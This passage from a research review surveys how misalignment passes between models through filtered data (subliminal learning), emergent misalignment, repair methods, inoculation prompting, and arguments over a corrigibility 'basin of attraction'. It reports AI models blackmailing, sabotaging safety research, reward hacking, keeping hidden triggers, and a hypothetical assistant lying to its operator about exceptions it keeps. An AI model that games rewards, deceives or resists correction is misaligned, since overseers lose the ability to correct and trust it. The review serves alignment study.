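The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or has no component in that direction, whatever the input is about.

Suppose that two weights, a and b, control a toy version of the business-plan model. Its candour depends on a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The teacher has become more flattering because a fell by 1, which also lowered its number output by 1. A student that starts with the original weights and learns to match this output lowers both weights equally, because the output is equally sensitive to both. It matches the teacher once each weight has fallen by 0.5, which gives it half of the teacher's added flattery. If the student's numbers depended on b − a instead, learning the same drop in output would raise a by 0.5 and make the student more candid.

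The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep the same direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small image classifier. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise.

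The student then recognised digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In 78% of steps, a tiny part of the update pointed towards digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects several times. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Compared with students of a teacher that had no favourite animal, students trained on these paraphrases showed a preference 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves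 were under 3 points, and there was no clear effect for owls.

The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, such as by calling them vicious bullies. Its students still preferred dolphins by 18.1 points more than the comparison students did. When the neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, its students' preference did not clearly change, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not the cause. A flawed model that rewrites text under a constitution might therefore pass on its flaw even if every rewritten sentence is unobjectionable. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write its corrective data instead of the worse-behaved Claude Opus 4, which should have reduced this risk.

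A favourite animal is a poor proxy for a value, however. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model, so they had mainly acquired the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

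### Misaligned teachers and strict filters

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) directly studied the transfer of misalignment. They made each teacher by training an aligned model on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. They then used each teacher to train a fresh copy of the original aligned model on harmless prompts.

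In supervised training, the student imitated the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it also learned the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token in those answers. For both, another model first removed misaligned or incoherent answers, using stricter thresholds than the final evaluation. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored the tokens, with the loss

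log π_student(y|x) − log π_teacher(y|x), averaged over the student's own answers

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers after training on everyday prompts or on mathematics problems. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers gave them 83.3% of the time.

| Training | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.6% | 25.6% |
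| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The everyday prompts included requests for advice, so some subtly bad advice may have passed the filter. That would help explain why these prompts transferred more misalignment than the mathematics problems did. It cannot explain the result of a further test, in which misalignment reached 21.8% even though the training text was the reference solutions to the mathematics problems and the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities.

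Filtering did not help in on-policy distillation either. A filter removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of the samples, but after three passes through the prompts, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The student had written all of the text, so the misalignment must have come from the teacher's scores. A flawed judge could make an aligned model misaligned in the same way.

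### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that shared weights are enough to pull a student towards its teacher, but not that they are necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models with different initial weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities on its own text.

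Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia models, but much less in OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore carry a trait that no reader would notice in any single example.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, studied transfer between model families, using answers to 20,000 general prompts. A Llama model trained on answers from a Qwen model denied about 35% of documented facts that are politically sensitive in China, up from 1%, even though the answers had been filtered for sensitive content. The filter removed only four answers. In another experiment, a model blackmailed in 26% of tests, up from about 5%, after learning from a Gemma model that nearly always did so. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role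 play made no difference, but replacing the answers to those prompts with a better-behaved model's answers cut the rate to 9%.

The same problem has appeared in Google's Gemini. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering the model's fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly, and traces Gemini's blackmail in a contrived test largely to the teacher model. These cases may involve subtle clues in the text rather than a signal that only a related model can absorb, but either way, deleting the obvious examples does not remove the trait.

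### Disputes over how fragile the effect is

Other researchers have struggled to produce subliminal learning. Africa and Mani dropped it from their set of flaws because they could not induce it reliably across models and datasets. Morgulis and Hewitt found that instructing the teacher to love an animal produced meaningful transfer in only one of four open models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common training shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The *rank* of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers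 when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original 9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to learning rates and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with 500,000 different sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

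A simple change to the model may be enough to give it a simple trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activations while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. When Morgulis and Hewitt installed the trait by adding such a direction, it passed to students in all four of their models, including when they trained all the weights.

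Feng and colleagues also found that an obvious defence, penalising changes to the student's starting weights, strengthened transfer, perhaps because the penalties favoured the simple change over memorising the sequences. Finding the responsible data is difficult too. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each token contributes to a trait. Training on the tokens that seemed least influential sometimes transferred as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

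### Training a successor and training oneself

In these experiments, the source of the data or scores had a trait that the student lacked. Developers create the same situation when they use a flawed model to write, rewrite or score data for a cleaner copy or a successor. Even after a filter removes the visible examples of the flaw, the remaining data can still shift the new model towards it.

When a flawed model trains on its own answers, the teacher and the student are the same model, so Δ is zero and the theorem implies no pull. In the toy example, the flattering model already matches its own numbers, so training on them leaves *a* unchanged. Since imitating unfiltered samples has no effect on average, any systematic push on the first step comes from which samples the filter keeps.

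This suggests that the hidden signal in a model's own answers mostly preserves its current behaviour, so any correction must come from filtering or rewriting those answers. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an established experimental result. It also implies that training on stored answers can hinder correction, because once the model has improved, its old answers come from a slightly worse version of it. On prompts where the filter rejected nothing, the original behaviour still fits the data best.

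The evidence fits this inference but does not settle it. Africa and Mani's control, unfiltered greedy self-training, barely changed emergent misalignment or sycophancy, although it did reduce reward hacking. Filtering alone also achieved little in Anthropic's honeypot-like scenarios. The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat from honest solutions was trained on the outputs of a model prompted to cheat. That source was worse than the student, so the result is not a clear counterexample.

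A direct test would train a flawed model and the sound model it came from on the same filtered answers from the flawed model. If the inference is right, the original model should get worse, and the flawed model should change only as much as the filtering makes it. Askin and colleagues did the half of this test that involves the original model in their supervised runs.

A model can also transmit a trait by filtering data. Feng and colleagues studied *logit-linear selection*, in which a biased model selects the training data but writes none of it. The model scores pairs in an existing preference dataset by how much an instruction to love owls increases its preference for the chosen answer, and a student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs with DPO. The students acquired the interest in owls. On one dataset they barely did so at β = 0.02, but transfer was much stronger at β = 0.16, even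 though a higher β is supposed to keep the student closer to its starting point. This selection was designed to transmit the trait, so an ordinary filter would probably transmit less, but a flawed model that filters its own data could still preserve its flaw through the examples it keeps.

An aligned teacher can use the same mechanism to correct a misaligned student. Askin and colleagues had aligned teachers train misaligned students on prompts that did not focus on safety. All three training methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level, even when the teacher only scored the student's own answers. A developer who still has a version of the model from before it became misaligned could use that version as the teacher.

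A stronger teacher model can correct a misaligned model less effectively than a weaker one. Africa and Mani took an 8-billion-parameter model that reward hacks and replaced up to half of its training answers with answers from an unaltered Llama model. Answers from a Llama model of the same size reduced reward hacking further, but answers from a 70-billion-parameter one weakened the correction.

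## How far a correction reaches beyond the training cases

An aligned teacher or a sound judge can correct only the answers a model gives during training. Users will also put the model in situations that no training prompt covered. Its behavior there depends on how similarly the network processes those situations and the training cases.

### What one update does elsewhere

Let f(x) be the log-odds of a good answer to prompt x. A small training step that raises f(x) changes the log-odds on another prompt x′ by an amount proportional to

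⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the weights. If it is positive, the correction spreads to x′. If it is zero, x′ is unaffected, and if it is negative, behaviour on x′ gets worse.

A correction can remove the bad answers in the situation it was trained on while leaving many in another. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer in situation s are −5 + g + l_s, where the weight g affects every situation and l_s affects only s. All weights start at zero, so the model answers badly 0.7% of the time everywhere. Training on insecure code then raises g and the coding weight by 3 each, which makes the rate 73% in coding and 12% elsewhere. A developer notices the 12% in ordinary chat and trains on good chat answers until the rate there is back to 0.7%. This lowers g and the chat weight by 1.5 each. The model now looks fixed in chat, but it still answers badly 38% of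 the time in coding. If the developer had trained on good code until the coding rate was back to 0.7%, both g and the coding weight would have returned to zero, and the rate would have been 0.7% in every situation.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior far beyond that task. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model went on to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight areas, including law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify,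 perhaps because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one with 2.1 million features. On 44 test prompts, they compared GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether that reduced misalignment.

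Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful is one the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm. On this account, pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of whom are more likely to give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters, which also makes the model more likely to say the other things they tend to say.

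The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

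A December 2025 follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that the harmful training had weakened. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of each assistant message. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, so the training had suppressed the usual assistant character as well as strengthening a bad one.

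This account still has to explain why a model doesn't learn only to write bad code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain. The toy model has the same property. Raising the coding log-odds by 6 through the coding weight alone takes a change of length 6, but splitting the increase between that weight and g takes a change of length 4.2.

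### Repairs with clean data

If the misalignment comes from a representation shared across domains, a few good examples from almost any domain should help. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using answers from an unaltered GPT-4o for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, as judged by GPT-4o with a written rubric. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. As in the toy model, training in another domain apparently stopped the misalignment from spreading but did not fully remove the original habit, here writing insecure code.

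Askin and colleagues repeated such repairs across twelve combinations of subject and task, with data built using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misalignment spread unevenly. A model trained to tutor badly became worse at tutoring in every subject, but its critiques worsened much less. The repairs generalized more broadly. Good data from most of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero on 240 varied prompts, regardless of which combination had caused it.

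*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared different kinds of repair data. The training set for Qwen2.5-14B mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with an equal number of ordinary chats. Epifano either changed part of the bad data before training or used what the paper calls *corrective replay*, which trains the already misaligned model for another 107 steps on 1,712 new examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a clean model from another family, wrote the corrections.

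| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Before training: delete a quarter of the bad examples | 26.8% |
| Before training: correct the same quarter | 19.5% |
| Before training: delete half | 26.3% |
| Before training: correct the same half | 14.1% |
| After training: ordinary chats | 14.9% |
| After training: corrections of the original medical prompts | 2.4% |
| After training: correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5% |

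Each figure averages three training runs, tested on 56 open questions with 20 answers to each. The table uses GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts, but corrective replay also beat ordinary chats when two other models were the judges. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.8 to 19.2 percentage points.

Deleting bad examples helped little, as in the experiments on filtered data from flawed teachers. Half of the replay's benefit came from any further training on decent chats. The other half required correct answers in the same field, though not necessarily to the prompts that had caused the damage. Explicitly telling the rewriter to be careful and avoid harm brought no measurable gain.

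Answers written by people worked no better than answers written by a model. In another variant, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and home improvement. The misalignment rate was 26.3% with answers that people had posted on Stack Exchange, about the same as with deletion alone. It was 21.8% with Gemini's rewrites of those answers, though the difference was not clear in one of the three judges' scores. The tone and structure typical of a model's answers may account for part of the reduction, which would fit OpenAI's finding about the suppressed assistant feature.

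### Repairs that use the flawed model's own text

The corrective answers in those repairs came from a sound source. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used text from the flawed model itself in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. The model summarised news articles, and the researchers paired each summary with one by Claude. They then trained the flawed model on 2,000 such pairs to identify its own summary. The researchers knew which model had written each summary, so the labels were reliable and the method does not depend on the flawed model's judgement of right and wrong.

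GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Its average misalignment score across a truthfulness test, eight open questions judged by GPT-4o and two scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Self-recognition training and three alternatives each lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. The alternatives used 2,000 examples each of correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general-knowledge questions. Self-recognition training was therefore not uniquely effective, and on a Qwen model it was the least effective of the four.

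Tagade and colleagues suggest that these repairs restore abilities that the harmful training damaged. Training on word counting reduced misalignment in Qwen models that had become worse at counting, but had no effect on one that had improved. Most of the misaligned models could no longer recognise their own summaries better than chance, and many gave inconsistent answers when asked who they were. Training two open models on randomly labelled pairs made their misalignment worse. This suggests that a damaged self-model contributes to misalignment, although training on random labels could also do harm in other ways.

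Self-reports, in which the model describes its own nature, were more useful for prevention. Mixing them into the harmful training data reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment more than mixing in ordinary good answers did. However, a clean GPT-4.1 trained on self-reports from the misaligned version became slightly more misaligned than that version, mainly in the agentic scenarios. Self-reports from the unmodified model did not have this effect. A flawed model's text was thus harmful for a clean model to imitate, even though it helped as material for a task with known answers.

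### Doubts about how robust these effects are

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question findings about both misalignment and its correction. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, about 40 sound examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. They report that once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and a repaired model could become misaligned again.

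Their evidence comes from one model and eight questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Answer length can't easily explain Epifano's main result on the same base model, because the answers in the ordinary chats were about as long as the corrections. But length may have helped make other repairs look faster or more lasting than they were.

Another difficulty is that many of these flaws were new and shallow. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. A flaw that appears in the last steps of a short run may be much easier to remove than one learned in pretraining or over months of reinforcement learning.

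Correction does not always remove a model's flaws, even when they were installed deliberately. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tried to realign unsafe versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with several fine-tuning methods, many of which had limited effect. In one case, realignment lowered Llama's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

### Good behaviour that spread

Good behavior can spread beyond the training cases even when no one has deliberately misaligned the model first. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote the conversations and the marking criteria. The model being trained generated its own answers, but the standard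 for judging them came from outside it.

The corrected model did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Statistically significant differences included 30 improvements and 3 declines. In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and deceptive reasoning. When the added conversations excluded health and science instead, the model improved on the health evaluations.

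These results are the strongest evidence here that training on a model's own answers can improve its behavior in situations far from the training cases. They do not show that a single internal mechanism controls all of its behavior. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two alignment evaluations was only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on another.

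### Corrections that stopped at chat

Anthropic's "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL" (2025) gives the clearest example of a correction that didn't reach far beyond its training cases. MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and the models began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts.

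*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this correction brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result *context-dependent misalignment*. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail by Claude 4 models to a similar gap between chat and agentic work.

Dubiński and colleagues found smaller gaps of the same kind in other repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers written by GPT-4.1. Misalignment on ordinary questions fell almost to zero. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original coding data, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. This is still low, so the chat training had corrected most of the flaw.

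Mixing good and bad data in a single run hid much more misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chats gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts and 22.3% of the time with the Python format. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

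The risk was known before emergent misalignment was reported. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared, and found that the behaviour could survive later imitation training, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. Dubiński and colleagues' models instead picked up their triggers from accidental features of the data.

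### Inoculation prompting

A different approach, *inoculation prompting*, changes what a model learns from bad behaviour. It adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. If a model cheats after being told that cheating is acceptable here, its cheating is weak evidence about its character.

One reason this can work is that training a model to imitate a bad answer raises the answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction raises that probability from 5% to 60%, the initial push on the log-odds falls from 0.95 to 0.40, so there is less pressure to change the model's general tendencies.

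Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The models in those experiments still learned to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit with Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that cheated under an inoculation prompt ended up about as aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

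Inoculation can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character usually reduced this to nearly zero, but repeating the prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model call itself Hitler.

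Self-generated data reduced this side effect in some models. In a separate experiment on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models trained on their own answers and reasoned throughout, which may be why inoculation worked better on them. When the researchers rewrote the prompts after the answers were generated and trained on the stored answers, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests.

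Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to express this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

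This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' success in steering generalisation with documents about a model spec. Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but are less effective at overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to tie reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to reward hack adopted those views. A model's ability to state and defend a principle is therefore poor evidence that the principle will govern what it learns from later training.

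### Reaching the situations where the flaw appears

A correction works outside training only if the training prompts include the situations where the flaw appears, or if the correction changes something those situations share with the prompts.

Random sampling is a poor way to meet the first condition. If a flaw appears only in situations that make up 0.1% of prompts, a set of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten. If the model gives eight answers to each prompt and misbehaves in 5% of its answers to those ten, the judge will receive about four bad answers among 80,000. A developer who knows where the flaw appears can add more of those prompts, as Anthropic did with its honeypot-like scenarios. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know which data caused a flaw is unlikely to guess its triggers.

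The other condition calls for data that act on the shared part of the flaw. *Teaching Claude Why* achieved this with advice to users that improved behaviour in agentic tests. Kaczér and colleagues developed an automatic way to choose such data while studying how to prevent emergent misalignment. They score each example of ordinary good behaviour by

(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_aligned is an aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, L_mis is the average for several deliberately misaligned models and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores about 0.5, while one with losses of 1.0 and 1.05 scores about 0.05. The first is more useful because a bad character would be much less likely to give it.

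Mixing high-scoring examples into the harmful data worked best overall of the defences tested. A KL penalty also prevented emergent misalignment, but it made some harmless new tasks hard to learn. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent until the researchers removed them.

This method needs an aligned reference model and examples of misalignment. Similarly, Wang and colleagues identified the effects of their toxic persona feature with prompts already known to expose the flaw. They leave open whether the same approach can find a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

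## Whether repeated rounds converge on better values

If one round of training leaves some flaws, developers can run another, and the improved model can write, judge or design the next round's training. Developers hope small improvements will accumulate, but they may not. The self-rewarding loop pushed a model towards whatever it already favoured, and recursive self-distillation made safe models comply with harmful requests. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a repeated process ends at the same place. Repeated training would improve a flawed model if good values had such a basin and the model started inside it.

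### Why a roughly corrigible agent might improve its successors

Christiano gave the best-known argument that a basin of attraction exists in *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses *corrigible* broadly, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and keep control of it.

An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and each generation may add more. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many slightly wrong agents would therefore push their successors in the same direction. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine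 instead of along a balance beam.

Suppose the business-plan model knows that its users want candour and that it tends to flatter them. If it is corrigible, it reports the habit and writes candid examples when developers ask it to help train the next version. Anthropic did something somewhat similar when it used Claude Sonnet 4 to write training data to counter that model's own misconduct, although people had to find the misconduct first.

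The argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to switch it off. Such an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they object to being misled. An agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals is more fragile, because a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's would make them adversaries.

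Christiano calls the argument informal and simplified. Some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin of attraction. Corrigibility learned in training can also fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else a model learns.

### Whether human values have a basin too

A corrigible agent converges on what its overseer wants, and the overseer may want the wrong things. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022) treats the overseer and the AI as one system that starts with distorted values. People may overweight a current ideology, prefer advisers who confirm their beliefs, or fail to guard against messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. The combined system would reach good values only if human values also had a basin of attraction. But if that basin is broad, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also recover from starting slightly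 wrong, which removes one reason to prefer corrigibility.

One commenter guessed that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others. A careful system could stay inside it by using its best current standards of reasoning to look for its own mistakes, if it removed them faster than it introduced new ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since by a generous estimate only three people were working full-time on such questions. Another commenter argued that corrigibility at least avoids making a wrong guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers who resist changing their minds could also make their errors permanent, whereas developers might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned.

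Repeated rounds may also have several possible end points. An AI influences the society in which its future overseers grow up, so people could approve of every step at the time and still reach an outcome that people today would be right to reject.

Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* lists what convergence would take. The AI must be willing to revise how it ranks outcomes, and remain willing after many revisions. It can't use its current ranking to decide whether to replace it, because keeping the current ranking always scores best by that ranking. The AI must also care what people want, so it has to be partly aligned from the start. Finally, the revisions must make net progress without any intermediate version leaving the basin, the region from which revisions lead towards alignment. This requires an AI able to contribute to a difficult research project.

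Dearnaley then sets out the reasoning that would lead an AI to seek such revisions. The AI recognises that its knowledge and computing power are limited, so its choices can be mistaken. Dearnaley defines a mistake in terms of purpose. Living things get their purpose from evolution, and the things they make, such as a spider's web, get theirs from their makers. The AI was also made, so its purpose is what its designers intended or, since they are fallible too, what they should have intended. Dearnaley warns that a model trained on human text may think of itself as human and overlook that its purpose comes from its designers, and suggests emphasising the argument in training.

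An AI could accept all of this and still not care what its designers intended, so the argument depends mostly on the requirement that the AI already cares. Teaching the argument might also achieve little, because a model can defend a principle that does not govern what it learns later, as in Jose and Stastny's experiments.

### Drift that the agent does not see as an error

Many flaws in corrigibility would correct themselves. If an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to drop that condition. Similarly, engineers can replace an awkward programming language on a space probe by radioing it new software, as long as the probe still responds. But a single faulty upload can stop it from responding to any later signal.

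Goal drift is harder to reverse because the agent has no reason to regard its new goal as a mistake. Suppose an AI assistant comes to care about its operator's close friends and decides never to act against them. This makes no difference until the operator falls out with those friends and tells the AI to obey without exceptions. The AI may then keep making an exception for the friends and lie about it.

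A defender of the basin argument can reply that an AI that lies about its changes has already left the basin, and that a corrigible AI would have helped its operator look for such exceptions earlier. But the defender then concedes that an innocent-looking change can move an agent out of the basin. To prevent this, the operator and the AI would have to anticipate the effects of ideas the AI has not had yet.

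An agent can also undermine its own corrigibility without knowing it. If its description of itself is wrong, it may approve harmful changes to itself or write poor training data for its successor while trying to help.

The number of possible kinds of drift also matters. If an AI could drift in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance of going uncorrected, there would be a 63% chance that at least one went uncorrected. However, the kinds of drift probably aren't independent. Valleys are common even though the ground in a valley rises in every direction from its lowest point, because the same geological processes shape all the directions at once. A strong motive to remain correctable might similarly counteract many kinds of drift together.

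### The engineering objection

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) argues that the basin is just an abstract description of how engineers normally work. They test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility keeps the AI from interfering with this process, but doesn't give engineers the understanding they need to fix the problems.

Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Lake tests quickly reveal leaks and drag, but the builders then have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship against stresses they have never observed. The storm represents an AI's situation after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what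 it does.

Several kinds of flaw could go undetected in every earlier test. An AI might have a desire that it never considers until it has the means to satisfy it. It might behave well out of habit, then drop the habit after examining it. Or it might defer to an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, so it would defer less as it becomes more capable.

Gillen argues that iteration stops helping once developers have fixed the problems they can see. Training against a bad behaviour makes it disappear, but may leave the cause in place while removing the evidence of it. A corrigible AI would report any flaws it noticed, but it would be guessing about its own future, as its developers are. Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases that estimate on working through hypothetical designs, and admits that this method could overstate the risk by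 encouraging people to invent implausible flaws.

Every flaw that developers fix still improves the odds of success. Gillen accepts this but expects the gains to level off quickly. Developers could also keep testing and correcting the AI while its situation changes, so that no change comes as a surprise. Gillen replies that a very capable AI would often know when it was being tested.

A commenter asked why an AI could not notice a problem while it still wanted to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most such changes of mind to be sudden. Others pointed out that people often lose a religious faith in stages over a long period, which would leave time to notice. The disagreement is partly empirical, and little evidence exists to settle it. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical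 work had tested the idea.

### A model with a threshold

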